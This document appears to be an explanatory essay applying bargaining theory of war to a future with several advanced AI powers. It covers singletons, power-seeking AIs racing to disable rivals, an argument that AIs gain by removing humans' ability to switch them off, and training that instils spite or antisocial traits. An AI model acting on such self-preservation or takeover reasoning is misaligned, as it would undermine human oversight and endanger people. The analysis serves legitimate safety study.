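# Could a world of many advanced AI powers avoid war? Bargaining theory, trade and the decline of great-power war

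## The claim that many AI powers could live without war

Writers on AI disagree about whether a world with several powerful AI systems, or several states and companies armed with them, could stay at peace. Some expect such a world to end in catastrophe or in one party's victory over the rest, and conclude that lasting peace needs a single ruler. Others hold that capable parties have little reason to fight, because war destroys things that both sides could have kept by settling. These optimists draw on bargaining theory and on research into whether trade prevents war, both of which are mostly about states. They also point out that the great powers have mostly avoided fighting one another directly since 1945.

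An advanced AI actor is a state or firm whose power rests on advanced AI, or an AI system acting on its own account. A multipolar AI world is a future in which several such actors hold independent power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to itself. A world government with a monopoly on serious weapons would qualify, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or an AI. A singleton is usually imagined as arising from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Such a lead is hard to keep. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1946, but by 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own.

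The pessimistic view is older than AI. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with humanity extinct, with civilisation thrown back by a collapse in population, or with the whole world under one government. By 2000 none of this had happened. Several states had nuclear weapons, nobody had a reliable defence against missiles, and leaders had largely stopped talking about nuclear war as winnable. Today's pessimists answer that Russell was unlucky in his timing. They argue that the balance had time to settle because nothing displaced the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, and that AI may unsettle it again. They find it hard to picture hostile powers improving their AI for centuries and carrying their rivalry into space without one of them ever getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest. On this view the rivalry ends when one power wins,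 or when the powers hand enforcement to something stronger than any of them, which is itself close to being a singleton.

A one percent chance of war each year comes to about a 63 percent chance of at least one war over a century. So the optimists need the yearly risk to keep falling, even if war is already unlikely in any given year.

### One winner or many

The optimistic claim matters only if several powers survive the arrival of advanced AI, and much of the older writing on AI safety assumed they would not. In that picture, the first AI able to improve itself does so in a fast loop, outpaces its rivals within hours or days, and ends up in control of everything. The outcome then depends only on whether that system has good aims, with no second try if it doesn't, and everyone has a reason to race.

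A world of many AIs of roughly equal power seems different in nearly every respect. A company that arrives a few months late loses little more than some market share. Designers can learn from a system that turns out badly, and the other systems can contain it if attack is not much easier than defence. The drawback is that competition never stops. An AI that spends part of its effort on human welfare may fall behind one that spends everything on growth, so even a population that starts out friendly could become less so over time.

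Whether one AI power comes to dominate or many coexist depends a good deal on how fast a lead compounds. A leader pulls away only if it can double its abilities several times before its nearest rival starts doing the same. If training a successor takes three to six months, a six-month head start allows one or two rounds. The leader must then quickly turn its lead into control. Sabotaging a rival's training runs through a cyberattack might be fast enough, but winning elections or cornering markets takes years. Rivals who watch a lead grow also have strong reason to form a coalition, and an actor able to beat any one of them may still lose to three together. However, internal politics hampers large human organisations and might not hamper AIs that share information directly, so an early advantage could compound for longer than any empire's did. On balance, a close race favours many powers,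 but only weakly, because self-improvement could turn out much faster than today's training schedules suggest.

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to calculate how probable a single winner is, a question they call "the polarity problem". They consider a power-seeking AI and a second one that lags behind it. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out a disabling attack, how long the follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags. The leader wins outright if its attack is ready before the follower's defence. Because the follower starts later, it loses even if building a defence takes exactly as long as building an attack. The time the two AIs take to become dangerous doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for both.

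The results depend heavily on the inputs. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence still takes 3, the probability falls to about three in a thousand. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer these figures as illustrations, and nobody knows the true values. They think there is a provisional case for expecting attack to be quicker than defence. In cyberwarfare, the attacker has the advantage when both sides spend little, because one vulnerability that the defender missed is enough. A defender who can spend enough to find nearly all the vulnerabilities may gain the advantage.

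They would still prefer many powers to one. Suppose each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI wins, there is a one in ten chance that it is on humanity's side. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would almost certainly be on humanity's side, and small allies sometimes get their way inside coalitions. I suspect most readers will doubt the assumption that each AI's chance is independent of the others'.

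The calculation holds only if each AI's chance of going wrong is independent of the others'. If every developer trains its systems in much the same way, the systems may all go wrong together, and humanity is back to one chance in ten.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that their preference reverses if the AIs fight persistently, because people could die as bystanders. They assume that the leading AI attacks as soon as it can, which the optimists dispute because they think it may prefer to settle.

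### "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war"

The boldest version of the optimistic claim comes from a June 2017 online discussion of a follow-up to *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post on how a program could choose a successor it can trust. One participant had proposed that any two sufficiently advanced agents will end up at war, because each could fake any evidence it offered about its goals, including its source code. Another disagreed, writing, "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". War wastes resources, the argument went, so it happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win, and then at least one of them is mistaken. Agents free of such mistakes would agree on the odds and divide the resources in that proportion. A side with a 70 percent chance of winning would take 70 percent of the resources, and both sides would avoid the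 losses of war.

A third participant brought up the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 gave two main reasons why rational states might fail to settle. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve that the other side cannot observe. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. The participant wrote that the bold claim "brushes off commitment problems". The participant allowed that this might turn out to be right for superintelligent machines, but saw no clear link between being intelligent and being able to bind oneself. The participant worried more about private information, since a party that thinks war is possible gains by exaggerating its strength.

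The optimist proposed that the two sides fight over one percent of the stakes, or simulate the war, and promise in advance to accept the result. But they may have no way to enforce that promise. Suppose country A would conquer country B nine times in ten, at a cost of a trillion dollars to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll, so agreeing to the roll raises B's chance of being conquered from 90 percent to 99 percent, and B does better to refuse.

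When pressed on this, the optimist replied that being "sufficiently rational" includes being able to bind oneself. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, so the difficulty becomes whether any real AI will fit the definition. The optimist also granted that bargaining between AIs is a hard problem about which people know almost nothing.

Clifton gives a fuller reply in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Clifton accepts that AGIs may have ways to avoid war that governments lack, such as letting the other side inspect copies of themselves or jointly building a new AI whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But AIs may be able to start a destructive war well before they can do any of this, and an AI that pauses to make itself easier to inspect may fall dangerously behind. Clifton also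 argues that bargaining can fail even when both sides are honest and can make firm promises, because each may commit to a demand before knowing what the other has committed to, and the demands may be incompatible.

### Who would be fighting whom

"War between AI powers" can mean several things, and an argument that works for one of them may be worthless for another.

States armed with AI are closest to what political scientists already study, because people still make the decisions while AI changes their weapons and how fast their economies and armies grow. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* gives reasons why war between such states may become more likely. Software can be copied for almost nothing, and leaders may believe that a war begun in cyberspace will stay there, so they may expect to lose less by fighting. A sufficiently advanced AI might also be impossible to detect, which would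 make a non-aggression pact hard to enforce.

*Will AI and humanity go to war* lists reasons for pessimism about peace between humans and autonomous AIs: people find AI capabilities hard to measure, the weapons would be new, the two sides may read the same evidence differently, and the AIs keep getting stronger, which makes any bargain hard to trust. AIs may also have a lasting motive for conflict because humans could switch them off. If an AI values each step of its future at 99 percent of the step before, a one percent risk per step of being switched off cuts the value of its expected future roughly in half, so it would give up a great deal to remove that risk. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, by contrast, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over one another tend to settle into patterns short of extermination, and that even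 an AGI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or keep out of their way. This argument depends on humans staying powerful. Humans would also need to stay powerful to do well from a bargain that divided the world by each side's odds of victory, since a five percent chance of winning would leave them with about five percent of the world.

The 2017 claim was about the third case, AIs facing one another. Hopes for new ways of reaching agreement are highest here, since two AIs might even merge into one that pursues a blend of both their goals. But a program that can copy itself anywhere is hard to punish for breaking its word, and AIs of very different design may understand each other less well than two humans do. Even if AIs do make peace with one another, that peace could do as little for humans as the European powers' agreements did for the people of Africa. Those powers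 had fought each other for centuries, yet they carved up most of the continent largely by negotiation.

### What holds the claim up

Optimists expect rival powers to reach a deal because of bargaining theory, which holds that if war does some damage to both sides, there is usually a settlement that both prefer to it. Trade should make settling more attractive, because war would also ruin commerce that both sides depend on, a thesis known as the commercial peace. Real governments are neither perfectly informed nor perfectly rational, but the long peace, the absence of direct large-scale war between great powers in the decades after 1945, is evidence that they can avoid such wars anyway. *The puzzle of war* combines the theory with the historical record and finds that the evidence largely fits a decline in war, with important caveats. One estimate published with it has deaths in conflict, as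 a share of world population, roughly halving each century from 1400 to 2000, but the passage of time explains only about 8 percent of the variation from year to year, so a decade of very deadly war would still be consistent with the trend.

Each of these three arguments could fail even if the others held. Two powers may have a good settlement available but be unable to promise to keep it, however much they trade. Trade may also do less to prevent war if AI can replace workers. *AGI and war* describes a country that conquers its neighbour, replaces the population with copies of its own AGIs, and keeps both the natural resources and the output it used to pay for. Both sides would still lose by fighting, so the bargaining argument would survive, but they would have less to lose. Finally, the long peace between great powers may depend on conditions that AI removes. *Fireside Friday* (2023),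 a post on the military history blog ACOUP, follows the historian Azar Gat in attributing that peace to industry and, even more, to nuclear weapons. Before industry, a victorious war was the best way for a ruler to get rich, because land and conquered subjects were worth far more than anything he could build with the same resources. Factories made building more profitable than conquest.

If AGI makes labour cheap and natural resources the scarce input again, conquest could become profitable, as it once was. That would weaken both the argument from trade and half of Gat's explanation. The other half, nuclear deterrence, would hold as long as no power could use AI to find the weapons or shoot them down.

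## Why a settlement usually beats a war

Both sides lose something in a war, yet people keep fighting wars. Fearon (1995) called this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and writers on AI conflict still start from the model he built to state it.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, say a territory or a supply of chips. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting whoever wins. A wins with probability 0.6. A's war value, which is what it expects to get by fighting after these losses, is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A refuses any settlement that gives it less than 0.5, and B refuses any that gives A more than 0.7, since that would leave B less than 0.3. If A's share lies between 0.5 and 0.7, both do better than they would by fighting. Political scientists call this set of divisions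 the bargaining range.

In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, then A needs at least p − a and B will concede at most p + b. The range of settlements both would accept therefore has width a + b, the sum of the costs. A higher p moves the whole range in A's favour without narrowing it. In the example the width is 0.2, the value that a war would destroy.

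In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein expresses the costs of war as d, the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The range then runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), so its width is d. (The draft prints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's war value, and the most A can get is what remains after B receives that.) If war destroys a fifth of the prize and A's chance of winning is still 0.6, A's share can be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68.

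A good reason to threaten war may not be a good reason to fight one. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize but expects war to be worth 0.5. A would rather fight than leave things as they are, and many scholars would have called the resulting war rational without looking further. But B expects only 0.3 from war, so it does better to hand over 0.2 and keep 0.5. That gives A as much as it expects from fighting, so its threat moves the border without a war.

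Fearon made the same complaint about the claim that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. The lack of a government explains why states can use force, but not why they would fight a destructive war over a division they could have agreed on without fighting. This matters for the case for a singleton, because the absence of a ruler causes war only if it somehow prevents a deal.

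### What the result assumes

The bargaining range depends on four assumptions: the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other in some other way, neither likes risk for its own sake, they agree on the odds of winning a war, and any settlement will hold. The last matters because a share of 0.4 is worth little to B if A can try to take it next year. Fearon thought the first three fairly mild.

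The two sides can disagree somewhat about the odds and still settle. If B thinks A has a 0.6 chance of winning, B will concede up to 0.7. If A puts its own chance at 0.75, it will demand at least 0.65, so any division that gives A between 0.65 and 0.7 satisfies both. Only when A puts its chance above 0.8 does it expect more than 0.7 from war, and then no division satisfies both. A settlement is therefore possible as long as A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than their combined costs of war.

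Dislike of risk makes settling easier, even when war has no costs. Suppose each side values a share of the prize at its square root, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71 as much as the whole. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning everything in a war, it would settle for a guaranteed share of at least 0.36. B, with a 40 percent chance, would settle for at least 0.16. These minimum shares add up to 0.52, which leaves nearly half the prize as room for a deal.

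### What AI does to the cost of war

Autonomous weapons reduce the losses from war by replacing soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that a government that loses fewer soldiers also loses less political support when it attacks. They expect more wars of aggression against weak countries and more low-level clashes between strong ones, any of which could escalate. Their argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI, or on the weapons harming more civilians than soldiers would.

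In the running example, suppose machines cut A's cost from 0.1 to 0.02. A's war value rises to 0.58, and the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.7. If B's cost also falls to 0.02, the range runs from 0.58 to 0.62. Some range remains as long as fighting has a cost for either side, so lower costs don't cause war by themselves. They do leave less room for error, because a disagreement about the odds now closes the range if it exceeds 0.04, compared with 0.2 before.

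Cheap war also changes who gets what. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, model a poor country that threatens a rich one, which can pay it to stay at home. When the rich country makes the offer, the payment depends on what war would cost the poor country and not at all on what it would cost the rich one. So a country that wants a large payment should persuade its target that the attacker would hardly feel the war. A robot army is good evidence of that, and its owner may collect without using it. (If the threatening side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, the target's costs matter instead.)

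It is uncertain how much wars between machines would reduce the human cost of fighting. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether war will stop costing lives or whether its logic will still require human sacrifice. If a government gives in only when its people suffer, destroying its machines may settle little, and the fighting will move on to the people behind them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect something similar from weaker defenders, who may turn to terrorism and assassination if they can't kill the attacker's soldiers. In the bargaining model, this raises the attacker's cost of war again. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, accepts that scholars increasingly link drones to leaders starting more conflicts, but argues that drones also limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft can't. Presumably this is partly because a lost drone leaves no dead crew to avenge.

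Very destructive weapons instead widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If war costs each side 0.5, A's war value falls to 0.1 and B's to −0.1. B would rather surrender the whole prize than fight, so any share for A from 0.1 to 1 beats war for both. (The range stops at 1 because A can't get more than the whole prize.) This is roughly how nuclear deterrence looks in the model. Costs this high make war a terrible choice, but the wide range leaves a great deal to bargain over, and the bargaining can go wrong.

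The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war also depends on the size of the prize, because the costs of war in the model are a share of the prize. A war that does $10 billion of damage costs 10% of the prize in a dispute over $100 billion, but only 0.1% in a dispute over $10 trillion. If rivals believe that the winner in AI will get most of the world's future output, they see a much larger prize, and the range narrows even if weapons stay just as destructive.

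The bargaining model also assumes that the actor weighs the costs of war. *The Prompt War* (2025), a study of how an AI model decides on military interventions, found that the odds of victory and domestic support influenced the decisions most. Costs had some effect but didn't fully deter the AI model, and international condemnation mattered more than military, economic or humanitarian losses. An actor that discounts its losses behaves as if war would do it little harm, even when the harm is great.

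### When one side is far stronger

Suppose A has a 0.98 chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.01. A's share of a settlement then lies between 0.97 and 0.99, and B's between 0.01 and 0.03. If war would cost B 0.02 or more, B's war value is zero or below, so B would accept a share of zero. The model still predicts peace, but B might see little difference between this peace and defeat. The settlement need not be fair, because it gives each side about what it could have taken by force.

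The most a weak party can get from a settlement depends mostly on how much the strong party would lose by fighting. In Goldstein's version of the model, if A wins with probability 0.98 but the war destroys a fifth of the prize, A can expect only 0.784 of the prize from fighting. B could then bargain for as much as 0.216, more than ten times its chance of winning. If the war destroys only a hundredth of the prize, the most B can get is about 0.03. Goldstein expects the losses from conflict to shrink as the gap in power grows, and says that strategic models no longer apply when the gap is like that between people and the ants whose hills they step on. Humans facing much stronger AIs might therefore lose their main source of bargaining power.

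The model also leaves out the cost of keeping the peace, which matters at this end of the scale. Treaties need inspectors, and each side has to monitor the other. If war would cost the two sides a combined 0.02 and a working treaty would cost 0.03 to run, the treaty isn't worth having.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a poor country can end up with a larger share of the goods than its share of the resources. Suppose the poor country has 10 units of resources and the rich one has 80, each divides its resources between weapons and goods, and the poor country would lose 5 units by fighting. The poor country puts everything into weapons. The rich one puts in 20, which leaves 60 units of goods in the world. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, so the poor country has a one-in-three chance of taking all 60. That chance is worth 20, or 15 after the losses from war, so the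 rich country gives it 15 and they stay at peace. The poor country started with a ninth of the resources and ends up with a quarter of the goods.

Economists call this the paradox of power. It holds only if a small budget still gives a decent chance of winning, which might not be true against a rival with much better AI. Even at peace, the sides in this model put a third of all resources into weapons that nobody fires.

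### What has to go wrong

If a deal always exists, something must stop rational agents from reaching it when they end up in conflict. Clifton lists the possible obstacles. A rational agent here is one that picks the option with the best expected outcome by its own standards, and a conflict is any outcome for which there was an alternative that all the parties would have preferred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses nearly the same definition of conflict, which covers far more than armed fighting and would include the arms build-up in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

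Clifton's full list has six entries, starting with the two that Fearon stressed:

- **Private information.** One side can't or won't reveal what it knows.
- **A commitment problem.** Neither side can rely on the other to keep the deal.
- **An indivisible stake and no lottery.** The parties can't split the prize and can't agree to draw for it either.
- **A bad equilibrium.** An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If each expects the other to attack, and attacking is the best reply to an attack, both attack, although both would hold back if they expected restraint.
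- **Miscoordination.** The two sides make incompatible demands, like two drivers who each expect the other to swerve.
- **Fear of punishment for cooperating.** An agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that the other side punishes cooperators. Clifton thinks this one implausible and includes it for completeness.

Clifton argues that the list is complete, apart from a few far-fetched cases. Suppose all parties know the relevant facts, can make binding promises of the form "I will cooperate if you do", and can draw lots over anything indivisible. Game theorists have shown that any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided it gives each party more than it could secure alone. So if no peaceful equilibrium exists, at least one of the first three problems must be present. If one exists and the parties fight anyway, they have either settled into a worse equilibrium or misread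 each other's plans.

Finding an item on the list doesn't mean that war will follow. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's own conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States bargain under uncertainty all the time and mostly don't fight. On this view, explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory is better at identifying what raises or lowers the risk.

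### Agents that like conflict

So far both sides have wanted the prize and nothing else. Clifton also considers agents whose preferences make fighting less costly to them.

Spite is a desire to see the other side do badly. Suppose that each side in the running example values one unit lost by the other as much as s units of its own gain. At s = 0.5, A demands at least about 0.57 and B will concede at most about 0.63, so two thirds of the bargaining range has gone. At s = 1 the only possible deal is 0.6, and above s = 1 no deal exists. By that point each side's losses please the other at least as much as they hurt the side that bears them, so the waste of war no longer counts against fighting. If only A is spiteful, its demand rises towards 0.7 but never reaches it, however large s becomes. One spiteful side therefore makes peace fragile, but peace becomes impossible only if both sides are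 spiteful enough or one cares about nothing but harm.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. If A insists on 0.65 and B insists that A get 0.55, they fight even though both demands lie inside the bargaining range. They behave as if they had made conflicting commitments, although neither chose to commit to anything.

Love of risk can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war, even when neither bears the other ill will. Suppose each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. With the same odds and costs as before, A would accept no less than 0.71 and B no less than 0.55, which add up to more than the prize. Fearon doubted that many leaders have been this fond of risk, with Hitler a possible exception, because a leader who keeps taking such gambles can expect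 to lose the state.

AI training might not weed out risk-takers in the same way. If developers run many versions of a system and keep only the top scorer, a version that takes big gambles is more likely to come top than a steadier one with the same average score.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes several ways in which training could produce spite. The most direct is scoring agents against one another. If an agent has 5 points and its rival has 6, giving up one point to make the rival lose three puts the agent ahead by 4 to 3, so training rewards the sabotage. Spite can also help an agent when its rivals know about it, because they give way to an opponent who will accept heavy losses to hurt them. An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing from it.

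Training can also leave agents vengeful. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each threatens endless punishment for any betrayal. Since no agent betrays another, none carries out the punishment, and training never teaches them that it is excessive.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. They admit that this is difficult, because a useful agent must sometimes punish cheats, and developers would need a test that separates punishment from spite. An AI might also get worse deals if its rivals know it isn't spiteful, although the researchers expect that effect to be small.

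Developers clearly could instil such traits on purpose. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) shifted language models towards the antisocial profiles of some humans by training them further on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires. This doesn't establish whether ordinary training does the same by accident, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now puts more weight on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in models.

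### Leaders, passion and mistakes

Fearon treated each state as a single rational actor, though he knew that leaders often enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He thought this very important in practice but set it aside to see whether war could happen without it. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) lists it among the reasons bargaining fails.

Even a leader who bears none of the costs of war can gain more from a settlement. In the running example, war is worth 0.6 to such a leader of A, and B would still concede up to 0.7. A deal becomes impossible only if victory brings the leader something that no treaty offers, such as glory or a firmer hold on office. If that is worth another 0.2, fighting is worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 to the leader, which is more than B would concede.

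This objection applies fully to states armed with AI, and perhaps more strongly than before, because machines spare the public the losses that would have turned it against the war. It also applies to companies whose managers would suffer little from damage to bystanders. It hardly applies to a single AI acting for itself, which both makes the decision and bears the losses.

Something like human passion could also keep AIs from reaching a settlement. Jackson and Morelli think that wars driven purely by revenge are rare, and that many wars with a religious or ideological cause were also failures of bargaining. They attribute the length of the Thirty Years' War partly to the difficulty of enforcing a new distribution of power. But they single out leaders who believe they are merely carrying out the orders of a higher being, because such people can't be bargained with. An AI doesn't lose its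 temper, but one with a fixed goal that allows no compromise would be just as hard to deal with, and one that had learned vengefulness from human examples would be spiteful in the sense above.

Misjudgement can prevent a settlement. War is complicated, so two staffs of military analysts can study the same facts and reach different conclusions. Fearon counted this as a limit on rationality and left it out of his theory. Better reasoning should shrink such errors, but for avoiding war, agreement matters more than accuracy. If A and B both wrongly believe that A would win nine times in ten, they settle peacefully on terms much too good for A. Two AIs with similar training may share their mistakes and so find it easy to agree, but a human government and an AI are less likely to make the same ones.

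## Private information and whether AI would reduce it

Two sides that reason without error can still go to war if one has private information about its strength or its resolve, meaning how much loss it will bear to get its way. Fearon pointed out that private information can't explain a war by itself, because war harms both sides and so each has a reason to tell the other whatever would prevent it. But if a side could get a better deal by lying, its rival has no reason to believe it even when it tells the truth.

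### A sensible gamble that ends in war

In the running example, A expects 0.5 from war. Now suppose A doesn't know what war would cost B. If the cost is 0.1, as before, B will accept any demand up to 0.7. If the cost is 0.4, as large as B's chance of winning, B expects 0 from war and will give up the whole prize. A makes a single demand, and they fight if B refuses.

A can demand 0.7, which B will accept whether its cost of war is high or low. If A demands everything instead, a high-cost B gives in, but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 0.5. If A thinks that B's cost is high with probability h, it expects 0.5 + 0.5h from demanding everything, which is more than 0.7 when h is above 0.4. At h = 0.5, A expects 0.75 from demanding everything, so it does, and there is an even chance of war.

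B can't talk A out of this, because a high-cost B would also say that it could easily bear a war. If A believed it, B would keep 0.3 instead of nothing. B could try to prove its resolve by doing something that a high-cost B wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army. However, Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, point out that such signals are generally informative only if they create a real risk of war, so trying to avoid a war this way can start one.

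Neither side has made a mistake here. Both know that A would win six times in ten, and A's estimate of B's cost may be as good as the evidence allows. So the 2017 optimist was wrong to say that war happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win. Better reasoning doesn't remove A's gamble, because only B knows its true cost.

Slantchev and Tarar analyze the same gamble when B's strength is hidden. A does best to make the generous offer only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is greater than d/(d + a + b), where d is the gap between B's two possible chances of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs of war. If B's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.2 and war costs each side 0.1, this threshold is 0.2/0.4, or one half. If machines cut each side's cost to 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.2/0.24, so A will gamble unless it is more than five-sixths sure that B is strong,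 and hidden strength becomes more likely to lead to war.

### Can both sides be optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave a simpler account, in which wars usually grow out of crises where "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism can't lead rational leaders to war, because an opponent's willingness to fight is itself evidence of the opponent's strength.

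They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything. A 4 looks good enough for Alice to play. But Bob wouldn't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, the best she can hope for with a 4 is a tie. So neither will play with a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and each lose the fee, so nobody plays, whatever they roll. In the same way, a government with excellent reports about its own troops should ask why the enemy, which has reports of its own, is also willing to fight.

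The argument assumes that a war needs both sides to stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay adopted these assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and didn't claim that every crisis fits them. Slantchev and Tarar think the second assumption produces the result. Alice can refuse to play, but a country can't refuse to be invaded. They show that if a country content with the status quo could always keep the talks going after its rival had decided to fight, it would never concede anything. The rival would always get less than it expected from war, and there would be peace only because it had no way to attack.

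Fey and Ramsay also argued that a refused offer ends the optimism. In the running example, A learns from a refusal that B's cost is low, so A would now rather offer better terms than fight. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this works only when there are just two possible types of rival. Suppose a rival's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, war costs each side 0.1, and the country making the offers thinks these chances are 42, 33 and 25 percent likely. Its best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest rival would accept. After a refusal, it thinks there is a 43 percent chance that it faces the strongest rival. That chance would have to be above 56 percent for it to do better by offering 0.65, which even the strongest rival would accept. Its second and final offer would therefore be 0.4, and the strongest rival would fight.

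Advanced AI actors might be better than human leaders at drawing conclusions from a rival's willingness to fight. This ability would prevent war between actors that could always fall back on a settlement procedure. If either could attack without the other's consent, A's gamble would still be worth taking.

### Evidence instead of words

If the danger comes from lying, the remedy is evidence that nobody can fake. The economists Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that the ability to provide such evidence can be enough to bring private information into the open. Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and B can prove which it is. Once A knows the cost, they split the savings from avoiding war evenly, which gives B 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 or 0.25, respectively. If B stays silent and A assumes an average cost, B gets 0.325, so a B with a cost of 0.1 or 0.2 does better to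 prove it. A then concludes that a silent B has a cost of 0.3 or 0.4 and will give it only 0.275, so a B with a cost of 0.3 also prefers to prove it. Only a B with the highest cost stays silent, so A can infer its cost too. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling can fail if A isn't sure that B can prove its cost, or if proof is expensive. It can also fail when the evidence would reveal something else that B needs to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it holds back as long as it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point. Since country 1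 makes the offer, a strong country 2 that let the inspectors in would get no more from a settlement than from a war, and it would suffer the sneak attack as well. It therefore keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has bound itself not to exploit what they find. In the general model, each party chooses a commitment device, a rule that sets what it will reveal and do based on the devices the others choose. If all the devices match, everyone reveals their information and carries out the agreed deal. If one party chooses a different device, the others punish it and tell it nothing.

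They prove that a peaceful equilibrium then exists, as it does when nothing is hidden and promises bind, as long as each party, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much from peace as it could secure while the others punished it. Without such devices there is no guarantee. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each hide what a good is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can be relied on to produce every trade that would benefit both.

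DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that each party knows its own strength, holds the same prior beliefs as the others about the hidden facts, and cannot disclose anything false. They also assume that each party can bind itself and read the other side's commitments correctly. No present-day human institution or AI system has these abilities, and DiGiovanni and Clifton offer the result as an ideal to aim for. Even with these abilities, the parties could fail to coordinate, because there are usually many peaceful equilibria, each with a different division of the prize.

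AIs might come closer to meeting these conditions than governments can. An AI could prove its commitments by showing its source code, but the code may also contain its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's code in full, work out what the commitments require, and report only that to the originals. If a copy tries to pass on something that the other side's device withheld, the box deletes its contents. The copies make all the decisions, so no mediator is needed, but both sides must trust the box and be sure that the copy they inspect matches the system they are dealing with. Separately trained AIs may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it together, since the commitments may be buried in the millions of numbers that make up a neural network.

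### What an AI actor may be unable to show

An actor can't disclose its own strength if it doesn't know it. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein gives several reasons why nobody may know how a war between AIs and humans would go. There is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. An AI's strategies emerge from training instead of being written by its developers, and a system that is predictable in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. The fighting might be over control of the internet more than over land, and biological and chemical weapons might not harm machines. The AIs could make decisions in nanoseconds, and there is no past war from which to judge how much that would help them.

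Goldstein accepts that shared ignorance does no harm if both sides make the same guess, but expects their guesses to differ, partly because the two sides would analyse evidence differently and partly because people may assume that AIs will always be docile. A government sure of an easy victory could then demand more than the AIs would concede. Bluffing would also work better than usual, because neither side could check a bluff against a reliable estimate. Most of these reasons apply less to two AIs of similar design, which would think at similar speeds and have similar weaknesses.

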